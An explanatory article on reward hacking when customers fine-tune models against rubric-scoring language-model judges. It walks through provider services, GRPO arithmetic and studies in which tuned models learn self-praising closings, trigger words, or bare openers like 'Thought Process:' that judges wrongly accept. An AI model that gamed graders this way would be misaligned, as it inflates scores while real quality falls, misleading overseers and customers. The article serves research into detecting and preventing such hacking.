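# How Models Tuned by Customers Exploit Language-Model Judges That Score by Rubric

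## How does a customer train a model against a language-model judge?

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) adapts a language model to a particular job by scoring its attempts at that job. The customer supplies questions and a scoring procedure, called the grader. The model in training (the tuned model, or "the policy" in most research papers) answers the questions, the grader gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the older method, the customer instead supplies questions with finished answers, and the model learns to imitate those answers. OpenAI, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft have sold RFT as a hosted service, in which the provider supplies the training system.

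Some graders are a few lines of code that compare an answer with a known solution. Others send the answer to a second language model, the judge, which scores it by a set of written instructions, the rubric. The judge's score is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for the quality the customer actually wants. Judges have biases, so some features of an answer, such as its length or confident tone, affect the score without making the answer better. Training pushes the tuned model towards whatever scores well, which may include those features. When the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, researchers call it reward hacking. OpenAI also calls it "grader hacking".

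### The training loop

A company might want a model to write replies to customers who ask for refunds. It might have a few hundred old requests, an order record for each, and a single rubric, "score 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and professional tone", but no perfect replies. Perfect replies would be of limited use as an answer key anyway, because two good replies to the same request may have almost no sentences in common.

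The company first uploads the requests as prompts. In the format that OpenAI, AWS and Microsoft share, each line of the file holds a conversation that ends with the customer's message, plus any extra fields the grader will need, in this case the order record. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples and gives a maximum of 50,000. A separate validation file holds prompts that the service uses only for measurement.

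After the customer attaches its grader and starts the job, the service draws a batch of prompts and has the model answer each one several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. The number of answers per prompt is adjustable; the sample configuration in AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models* uses four, and research runs often use more. The grader scores every answer. The service then applies what OpenAI describes as a policy-gradient update, a small change to the model's weights that makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats until the data run out or the customer stops the job at a saved checkpoint.

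Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for hosted models, uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. GRPO compares each answer's score with the scores of the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four replies to one refund request and the judge scores them 5, 6, 6 and 7. The average is 6, so the update makes the reply with 7 more likely and the reply with 5 less likely, while the other two have little effect. If all four had scored 6, the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. This is why the providers tell customers to test the model before training it. AWS advises against reinforcement fine-tuning if the starting model already earns more than 95 per cent of the reward, and recommends supervised fine-tuning first if it earns none.

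The update works from the number alone. Whether the reply with 7 earned its extra point by naming the right refund or by running to three courteous paragraphs makes no difference to the arithmetic. AWS's sample configuration also sets to zero the weight of the usual penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, so in that configuration little besides the grader's score shapes what the model learns. (How comparison within a group can amplify a small bias is a matter for the mathematics of GRPO.)

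While the job runs, the customer can watch the average reward on the training prompts and on the validation prompts. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* documentation lists a large gap between the two curves as a possible sign of reward hacking. This check can miss reward hacking because the same grader produces both curves. If a judge favours long replies on every prompt, a model that learns to write long replies will raise both curves without opening a gap. OpenAI recommends a check that doesn't rely on the judge alone, in which human experts score a sample of the tuned model's answers and the customer sees whether their scores rise along with the judge's.

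### Why customers use judges at all

All three providers prefer that customers grade with code when code is sufficient. In an April post on its developer blog, Microsoft (2026) advises customers to use deterministic graders by default, because they are faster, cheaper and more reproducible, and to use a judge when the output is open-ended or the score must give partial credit on several dimensions at once. OpenAI's *Graders* guide similarly recommends using another language model to grade "when code falls short".

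Code can misgrade even simple answers. AWS gives the example of "1/3", "0.333" and "one-third", which are the same answer but which a string comparison would treat as different. Coherence and relevance are even harder to check with code. For the refund company, a program could check that a reply contains the amount in the order record, but it could not easily check that the reply answers the customer's question, or detect that "we're sorry you feel that way" is the wrong thing to write to someone who received a broken kettle. Human graders could do both, but a training run needs a score for every sampled answer, and 300 prompts with four replies each produce 1,200 replies in a single pass through the data.

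*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is an early research paper on the method. It proposed a written checklist for each prompt, applied by a language-model judge, to fill a gap between two existing techniques. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had worked well for mathematics and programming, but it needs answers that a program can check. Reward models, the usual substitute, learn to score from large numbers of human comparisons between pairs of answers, and they tend to reward superficial features such as length and formatting. Gunjal and colleagues tested the checklists in medicine and science, where a good answer has many parts.

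The providers disagree about how well RFT suits style and tone. Microsoft's April post says RFT is "not a fit for style or tone" and recommends prompt engineering or supervised fine-tuning instead, although the same post names "tone adherence" among the things a model grader can score. AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* includes tone among the objectives for a grader, and OpenAI lists style among the objectives RFT can serve. OpenAI also cautions that RFT works best where qualified experts, working independently, would reach the same answer. The refund company's rubric only partly fits that condition, because two experienced support managers would probably agree on whether the amount is right but might well differ by two or three points on professional tone.

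### A model grader, field by field

OpenAI's documentation of its judge format shows what passes between the tuned model, the judge and the training algorithm. Microsoft uses nearly the same format. The customer writes a prompt for the judge with placeholders in double curly braces, and the service fills them in for every answer. Placeholders can draw only on the `item` fields, which come from the customer's data file, and the `sample` fields, which hold what the tuned model has just produced. The main settings for the refund company might look like this.

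| Setting | What it holds | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | The kind of grader | `score_model`, a judge that returns a number |
| `input` | The judge's prompt, with gaps | The rubric, then the customer's message, the order record and the sampled reply |
| `model` | The judge | One of the models that the provider permits |
| `range` | Lowest and highest score | 0 to 10 |
| `sampling_params` | How the judge generates its verdict | For a reasoning model, how much effort to spend |

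The judge replies in a fixed structure with two parts. The `result` is a number, which becomes the reward. The `steps` are a list of reasoning steps, each with a description and a conclusion, which OpenAI says are meant to give the judge some room to think. For example, a refund reply might get a `result` of 7, with one step noting that the amount matches the order record and another that the reply gives no date for the payment. A customer can read the steps afterwards to see why a reply got its score, but they don't count toward the reward.

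If the judge returns something other than a number, the answer scores 0. If it returns a number outside the range, the service changes the score to the nearest limit, so on a scale of 0 to 10, a score of 100 becomes 10. Because 0 is the lowest score on that scale, a tuned model gains nothing by preventing the judge from returning a number.

That protection depends on the range, however. On a scale from −1 to 1, a reply that left the judge unable to produce a number would get 0, which is better than the score of a reply the judge rated below 0. A range of 0 to 1 can cause a different problem. OpenAI suggests that a grader prompt might tell the judge to return −1.0 when the inputs fail some condition, but with this range the service would raise that score to 0, so the penalty would be no worse than an ordinary failing score.

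A customer can also combine a judge with code in what OpenAI calls a multigrader, which feeds several scores into one formula. In OpenAI's example, a model answers questions about the security policy of a fictional company, Copernicus. The model returns a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. A string comparison scores the verdict 0 or 1. GPT-4o, the judge, scores the explanation from 0 to 1, using the policy, descriptions of five score levels, and several sample answers that have already been scored. The reward is the average of the two scores. A correct verdict with an explanation scored 0.75 therefore earns 0.875, but a wrong verdict can still earn 0.5 if the judge gives the explanation full marks.

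The refund company's grader uses a ten-point scale with no description of what a 4 or an 8 looks like. It has no scored examples, and code doesn't calculate any part of the score.

Both OpenAI and AWS urge customers to test a judge before they train against it. OpenAI recommends collecting answers of known quality, having experts rank them, and confirming that the judge ranks them in the same order. AWS recommends that the judge agree with human evaluators at least as often as the evaluators agree with one another. Either check will catch a judge that cannot tell a good refund reply from a bad one, but neither can cover kinds of answer that nobody has written yet, and a tuned model may produce some of those over a few hundred updates.

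### One overall score or a list of criteria

The refund company's judge has to fold accuracy, completeness and tone into a single figure. The company never states how much each should count, and the judge may weigh them differently from one reply to the next. The main alternative is to split the rubric into separate criteria, have the judge answer yes or no to each, and let a formula do the adding. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, with *k* criteria, the reward is

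$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1 (for positive weights), so that a prompt with twenty criteria does not count for more than a prompt with seven.

In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues gave each criterion labelled "essential" a weight of 1.0, each "important" one 0.7 and each "optional" one 0.3. The refund company could use those weights for three criteria: the reply states the refund amount in the order record (essential, 1.0), tells the customer when the money will arrive (important, 0.7) and apologises for the trouble (optional, 0.3). The weights add up to 2.0.

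A reply that gives the right amount and apologises but mentions no date scores (1.0 + 0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65. A reply that apologises and gives a date but states the wrong amount scores (0 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.5. The company can see from the formula what it is rewarding, and it may decide that 0.5 is too high for a reply with the wrong amount. It can also calculate how much each of the judge's mistakes changes the reward. Suppose the first reply contains the phrase "your refund will be with you soon" and the judge accepts "soon" as a date. This false positive, which gives the reply credit it does not deserve, raises the reward from 0.65 to 1.0.

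Gunjal and colleagues also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the whole list of criteria with their labels but returns one overall score from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, using GRPO with 16 sampled answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Other language models had written between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt, using reference answers as a guide. Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 score without a rubric, it brought relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The fixed weighted sum was easier to interpret, but they thought it could be brittle and hard to tune.

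GPT-4o-mini scored answers in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so part of the 31 per cent gain could come from the model learning to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. The multiple-choice gain is smaller, but this concern applies less to it.

In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The model trained with a judge that had only a 1-to-10 scale scored 23.9 per cent, the lowest of any trained with a judge. Giving the judge a reference answer to compare against raised the score to 31.7 per cent. A rubric written without a reference answer did about as well, at 32.0 per cent, and a rubric written from one reached 35.9 per cent, slightly above the 34.8 per cent for criteria written by human experts. Gunjal and colleagues also tested a fixed list of generic criteria, such as that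 the response is concise and contains correct information, which they applied to every prompt. This list did worse than criteria written for each prompt, and of all their variants it most resembles the refund company's rubric.

### Where the services stand

OpenAI's service, the best documented of the three, is closing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page in early August 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers will be unable to create new jobs from 6 January 2027.

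OpenAI lets customers use RFT on only one model, o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025. It has scheduled both o4-mini and its tuned versions to shut down on 23 October 2026. Unless OpenAI adds another model, customers will have nothing to tune with RFT for about the last eleven weeks before the January deadline. Several of the models that OpenAI permits as judges are also scheduled to shut down that autumn.

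AWS, by contrast, has expanded its reinforcement fine-tuning service. It launched the service on Bedrock in December 2025 with one tunable model, its own Nova 2 Lite (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average*, 2025). In February 2026, it added two open-weight models, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). Bedrock's documentation still listed the same three models in late August 2026.

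A Bedrock customer can use a judge in two ways. In the web console, the customer selects "Model as judge" and types in the evaluation instructions, according to AWS's launch post, *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning*. In the programming interface, the only grader type listed in AWS's *GraderConfig* reference is a Lambda function, which is customer code that AWS runs on demand. AWS's guide for its Nova models shows how to call a judge from inside such a function. Writing the function takes more work, but it lets the customer decide what happens when the judge returns nonsense, whereas OpenAI's format fixes that rule in advance.

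SageMaker AI, a separate AWS service for building and training models, has the widest choice of models. On 25 March 2026, it added open-weight models ranging from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to gpt-oss-120b (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). They include several of the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models that researchers use in their own experiments, as well as Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, a larger version of the model that Gunjal and colleagues trained. Customers do not have to manage any hardware to train them.

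Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, uses OpenAI's grader format as well as its models. RFT for o4-mini became generally available there on 10 September 2025, according to *o4-mini Reinforcement Fine-tuning (RFT) Now Generally Available on Azure AI Foundry* (Muralidharan, 2025). In May 2026, Microsoft moved RFT for GPT-5 from preview to what it calls gated general availability, which means full production support but by invitation only (Microsoft, 2026). Foundry automatically pauses a job once training and grading have cost a total of $5,000. The customer can then deploy the latest checkpoint or pay to continue.

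Foundry's customers also depend on judges that Microsoft may soon retire. In its April post, Microsoft added three GPT-4.1 models to the judges customers can choose, and by June its retirement schedule listed all three for 14 October 2026. A company that tested its refund rubric against one of them in the spring would need to repeat the test with a different judge before its next training run, because the new judge may score the same replies differently.

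## Why does training find a judge's biases?

Two judges can give the same refund reply different scores, because a judge's score depends on more than the quality of the reply. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as a sum of three terms:

$$J(x,y,\mathcal{R}) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

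Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\mathcal{R}$ the rubric. $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality the customer wants, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is noise, the part of the score that would change if the judge scored the same answer again. Suppose a refund reply deserves a 6. The judge adds a point because the reply ends by praising itself, and noise lowers the score by half a point. The company sees only the final score of 6.5 and can't separate it into these parts.

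Training can raise this sum through either quality or bias. Reward hacking is the case in which the average bias term rises while average quality stays level or falls:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[B(y)] > 0 \quad\text{while}\quad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}(x,y)] \le 0$$

In ordinary training, nobody can check this condition directly, because nobody can observe true quality. The company could ask its support managers to score a sample of replies, but their scores would also be estimates with errors of their own.

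Noise does less damage than bias because the tuned model cannot learn to cause it. A reply that gains half a point by luck is as likely to lose half a point next time. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write code while randomly flipping the results of the tests that scored them. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that flipping up to 15 per cent of results for whole groups of answers kept the best score within 2 points of the run without errors. Flipping 10 per cent of individual results lowered the best score by more, between 3.0 and 4.7 points. Plesner and colleagues caution that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

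Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random errors with blind spots in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained small models on sums of decimal numbers, using a checker that was correct apart from one error they added. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy. In another run, the checker gave full marks to any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and almost all its answers became wrong. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and mostly kept its working correct, but its accuracy levelled off early. Gupta and Joshi give the accuracies as 85.6 per cent with a correct checker, 64.3 per cent with "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent with "python".

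### What GRPO does with a small bonus

The number that decides how strongly GRPO favours an answer is its advantage. This is the answer's difference from the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the scores are spread out:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ the group average and $s$ the standard deviation.

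Suppose the refund company samples eight equally good replies to one request and divides the judge's ten-point scores by ten. Five replies score 0.50, and the other three score 0.60 because they end with a line such as "This reply fully resolves your request."

The mean score is (5 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.60) / 8 = 0.5375. The five plain replies are 0.0375 below the mean and the three self-praising ones are 0.0625 above it, so the standard deviation is about 0.048. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about −0.77 for each plain reply and +1.29 for each self-praising one. The update therefore makes the self-praising last line more likely, although that line adds nothing for the customer.

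If the judge's preference were ten times weaker, the result would be the same:

| Bonus for the last line | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage without the line | Advantage with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5375 | 0.0484 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.50375 | 0.00484 | −0.77 | +1.29 |

The smaller bonus shrinks the standard deviation and each score's distance from the mean by the same factor, so dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives the same advantage as before. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper about recommendation systems, proves a general version of this. If seven of eight answers tie and the eighth scores slightly higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group.

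These numbers vary slightly with the implementation. Most implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, the 0.01 bonus would give an advantage of 1.26. Some implementations divide by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation, which lowers the 1.29 to 1.21.

A tiny bias gets this full weight only when the answers otherwise tie. Suppose the eight replies instead score 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. Adding 0.01 to one of the 0.5 scores would raise that reply's advantage from 0 to only about 0.07, because the standard deviation is now 0.12. Ties may become more common as training continues, if most sampled replies come to state the right amount and little else distinguishes them to the judge.

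Dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies noise too. If a judge gives one reply an extra 0.01 by chance, that reply gets a large advantage. But the kinds of replies that benefit from chance differ from group to group, so these updates mostly cancel out over hundreds of prompts. The updates from a bias add up because it raises the score of the same last line every time.

AWS uses GRPO on Bedrock, but other hosted services may use other algorithms, and the choice matters for small biases. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the difference between GRPO and two common variants. One of them, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by it. A self-praising reply in the example would then get +0.0625 for a bonus of 0.10 and +0.00625 for a bonus of 0.01, so a small bias would have a small effect. It would still push training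 in the same direction, and Egashira and colleagues found similar results with Dr. GRPO in their experiments.

### Planting a bias on purpose

The arithmetic shows how a bias can gain weight within one group. To see whether a model finds and exploits one over a whole training run, researchers need to know which bias to look for and what the score would have been without it. Wang and colleagues built a test environment for this called CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. It uses two judges. One scores each answer by the rubric in the ordinary way, and the other checks only whether the answer contains a chosen feature. The score used for training is

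$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha \cdot b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 if it does not, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus. Because CHERRL records the two parts separately, the researchers can watch the training score rise and see whether the ordinary rubric score, which they call the clean score, rises with it.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using GRPO. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, served as both judges. The prompts came either from VerInstruct, a dataset for training models to follow detailed instructions, or from HealthBench, the set of clinical conversations that Gunjal and colleagues also used. In the main experiments the bonus was 0.5 and the clean score ran from 0 to 1, so a mediocre answer with the rewarded feature could match a perfect answer without it.

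Each run had one planted bias, chosen from four:

- a lexical bias, which rewarded particular wording (on VerInstruct the model came to repeat "empower" and related words, and on HealthBench it closed its answers with "feel free" to ask more)
- a tone bias, which rewarded polite or reassuring closing remarks
- a self-praise bias, which rewarded statements that the answer was good or met the request
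- a format bias, which rewarded a rigid layout (on VerInstruct, three explicit parts).

There were eight runs, one for each combination of four biases and two datasets. Reward hacking appeared in six of them, where the training score kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell.

The researchers dated the onset of hacking by combining two measurements. The first is the average gap between the training score and the clean score. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that one answer in five receives the bonus. The second is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the shortcut, which they measured with fixed text-matching rules. They smoothed both figures over five steps and found the first step where both passed their thresholds. Because any single choice of thresholds would be arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15 to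 30 per cent, and took the step that came up most often.

"High-scoring" here means a training score of at least 0.99. An answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to reach that level, so answers that use the shortcut tend to fill this group soon after the model starts using it. As a check, five of the researchers rated how visible the shortcut was in 120 answers, without knowing which stage of training each came from. All five agreed on 85 of the answers, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

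### Which biases training finds first

Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues explain the spread by how often each shortcut accompanied good work early in training, before hacking had begun. They measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, counting an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p\,/\,(1-p)}{q\,/\,(1-q)}$$

In this formula, $p$ is the share of successful answers that contain the shortcut, and $q$ is the share of unsuccessful answers that contain it. Suppose the shortcut appears in 20 of 100 successful answers and 30 of 100 unsuccessful ones. The odds are then 20 to 80, or 0.25, among successes and 30 to 70, or about 0.43, among failures. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.58, so the shortcut is more common in unsuccessful answers. A ratio above 1 would mean that it is more common in successful ones.

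| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range over the twelve thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | – | No hacking | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
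| HealthBench | Format | – | No hacking | – |

Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio went with an earlier onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut found mostly in good answers becomes more common as training rewards those answers. Suppose the refund model tends to write "feel free to contact us again" at the end of its more complete replies. Training that rewards completeness then makes the phrase more common, even if the phrase itself doesn't affect the judge's score. If the judge does give the phrase a bonus, more and more groups will contain replies both with and without it, and the bonus can reinforce the phrase in each of those groups. A self-praising line that appears mostly in weak replies gets no such help, and the clean part of the score tends to favor replies without it.

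Egashira and colleagues found something similar in their arithmetic task. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as the rewarded trigger, and calculated the average score a correct checker would give answers containing each one. Rare phrases that tended to appear in correct answers became more common during training, and accuracy levelled off early. Those that tended to appear in wrong answers faded and did no harm. In CHERRL, self-praise also tended to appear in weak answers, but it eventually took over, at steps 460 and 478. Egashira and colleagues stopped at step 500, so some of their harmless phrases might have done harm in a longer run.

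The odds ratios are rough. On VerInstruct, the ratio for the format bias was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60. That change of 0.15 is about two thirds of the gap between the format bias, at 0.86, and the lexical bias, at 1.09. The correlation is also based on only six runs. Self-praise is clearly separated from the other biases in both datasets, but the order of the others is less certain.

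A shortcut's frequency probably matters too, and the odds ratio doesn't measure it. A shortcut can go with good answers and still be so rare that training seldom samples it. Wang and colleagues attribute the two runs without hacking to rarity, since polite closings are unusual in answers to VerInstruct's detailed instructions, as are rigid layouts in replies to medical questions. They expect that more training would have found both biases, but they didn't test this.

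In two of the eight settings, the bonus was raised from 0.3 to 1.0. The lexical bias on HealthBench then began at step 70 instead of 133, and the format bias on VerInstruct at step 262 instead of 316. More than tripling the bonus therefore shortened the time to onset by less than half in both cases. This is roughly what the GRPO arithmetic predicts for real groups of answers. Because those answers differ in quality, the size of a bias has some effect, but a less than proportional one.

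Once hacking had started, it usually spread quickly. In most runs, use of the shortcut grew by at least 40 per cent over the next 100 steps. The format bias on VerInstruct was the exception. To find out why, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature 300 times. It produced the lexical feature every time, the tone 98.67 per cent of the time and self-praise 95 per cent of the time, but the correct format only 66 per cent of the time. This difficulty seems to explain the slow spread, since a larger bonus did not speed it up. At all three bonus sizes, the model took about 140 steps to increase its use of the format from 20 to 30 per cent of its high-scoring answers. A larger model might produce the format easily, which would remove this delay.

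### What the shortcuts cost

On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the clean score alone. It reached only 44.4 with the lexical bias and 43.2 with the tone bias, so these runs lost most of the gain. With the self-praise bias it scored 36.1, well below its score before training.

On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7 and the model trained cleanly on VerInstruct scored 33.3. The three hacked models trained on VerInstruct all scored below the untrained one, with 27.3 each for the lexical and format biases and 23.7 for self-praise. On both datasets, training took longest to find the self-praise bias, which was also the most damaging afterwards.

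A general-purpose test could have missed this hacking. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the cleanly trained model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge in that test shares some of the preferences that the hacked models had learned to satisfy. If so, a company that checked its tuned model with a second judge could see a higher score because of those shared preferences rather than because the answers were better.

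The average reward doesn't reveal hacking, since it rises in both hacked and healthy runs. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to detect hacking from the sampled answers. They gave a language-model agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores from each run, but not the separate clean scores. The agent could compare early and late answers, guess at a shortcut and count how often it appeared at the steps in between. It detected hacking in all six runs and estimated when it began with an average error of 20 steps, at a cost of about five cents per run. A simpler monitor, which examined a few answers at a time without comparing stages of training, missed three of the six. Comparing stages helps because a polite closing looks harmless in a single answer, and becomes suspicious only when it appears in most of the late answers and few of the early ones.

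### Flaws that nobody planted

CHERRL's main limitation is that its biases were planted. The second judge was told what to look for and gave the same bonus every time it found it. A judge's own biases may be smaller and less consistent, and may conflict with one another. Consistency seems to matter, since Gupta and Joshi note that models in the arithmetic experiments never exploited a trigger that worked only half the time. They also list CHERRL among the influential results that rest on a single random seed or a single pairing of tuned model and judge. CHERRL's clean score comes from an ordinary language-model judge with its own biases, although two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by only 0.095 on average.

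Planting a bias does leave little doubt about the cause. When a model starts to praise itself in a run that rewards self-praise, and the clean score stops improving, the bonus is the obvious explanation. Researchers have also reported self-praise in ordinary training, where nobody designed the judge's mistakes.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which existing flaws in unmodified judges a model would exploit first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using judges that compared each answer with a reference solution and marked it right or wrong. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a bare assurance that the solution is correct. Lyu and colleagues collected 14 kinds of these empty answers and measured how often each judge accepted each kind.

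A high acceptance rate is not enough by itself, because training can reinforce only what the model actually writes. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers sampled per training step (256 in their runs), $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting model's answers that contain the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. The product is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step at the start of training.

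In one run, the model claimed in 2.13 per cent of its attempts that its "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. The judge accepted this claim 61 per cent of the time, for an exposure of 3.33. In 0.59 per cent of its attempts, the model asserted that the answer followed from known theorems, without doing the work. The judge accepted that 90 per cent of the time, for an exposure of 1.35. Training found the claim about algorithms first, at step 60, though someone who tested only the judge would have worried more about the claim about theorems.

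In all 12 main runs where hacking occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first pattern in 6 of these runs, and the model's own habits alone in 2. Exposure predicts only which pattern the model exploits first. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it. Once most answers in a group contain the same pattern, one with a higher acceptance rate has an advantage over it.

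Hacking occurred in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. The way GRPO calculates advantage may explain much of this difference. On the hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers early in training, so an accepted trick stood out from its group and received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On the easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds, mostly because the answers were right, and the same trick received only 0.7 to 0.8. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

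The judges' flaws were already there, but Lyu and colleagues had to teach the model the tricks that exploit them. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produced one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and it never began to hack in 300 steps of training. The researchers raised these rates by first fine-tuning the model on examples that included the empty answers. Their result is therefore good evidence about the order in which training finds flaws, but weaker evidence about how often it would find them unaided.

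The refund company's model may need less help to find its judge's bias. Few models answer a mathematics problem with only a claim to be right, but a polite, confident last line is a normal way to end a letter to a customer. If the model writes such a line in one reply out of ten before training, almost every batch will contain some, and even a slight preference in the judge can reinforce them from the first step.

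## Can a single token or an opening phrase earn a passing score?

Lyu and colleagues had to teach their model to write empty answers before it could exploit them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that began writing them during training without being taught. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer and returned yes or no. By the end of the run, the model replied to 94.26 per cent of 5,000 new questions with only "Thought Process:". It replied to another 3 per cent with only "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and to nearly all the rest with a similar opener and nothing after it. The judge marked about 90 per cent of these replies as correct.

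Many worked solutions begin with an opener, so the model only had to learn to stop there. If a judge accepts a bare opener nine times in ten, a model that solves fewer than nine questions in ten scores higher by giving only the opener. The run used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO. It included a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, but the penalty did not prevent the collapse.

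Other researchers have seen similar collapses. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of mathematics judges from two months earlier, the tuned model learned unaided to exploit a trained judge that accepted empty symbols and gibberish. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained models with GRPO against Qwen3-30B, a newer judge, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. False positives caused a collapse in five of the ten runs on MATH, which contains competition-style problems, and in three of the ten on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the models that collapsed on MATH mostly ended up producing empty outputs, within about 170 steps. The other five MATH runs did not collapse, although the judge had the same weakness.

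### Ten answers with nothing in them

To measure how common the weakness is, Zhao and colleagues wrote ten responses that contain no answer. Four are a space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Two are the openers "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The rest are the word "Solution" and its equivalents in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers submitted each one as the entire answer to every question in five test sets: GSM8K, MATH, 933 AIME mathematics competition problems, and two sets that cover many subjects (Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning). No response could be right, so every yes from a judge was a false positive. The prompt for the general-purpose judges included an instruction to return no if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

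| Judge | Average false-positive rate (%) | Highest rate for one response on one test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 |
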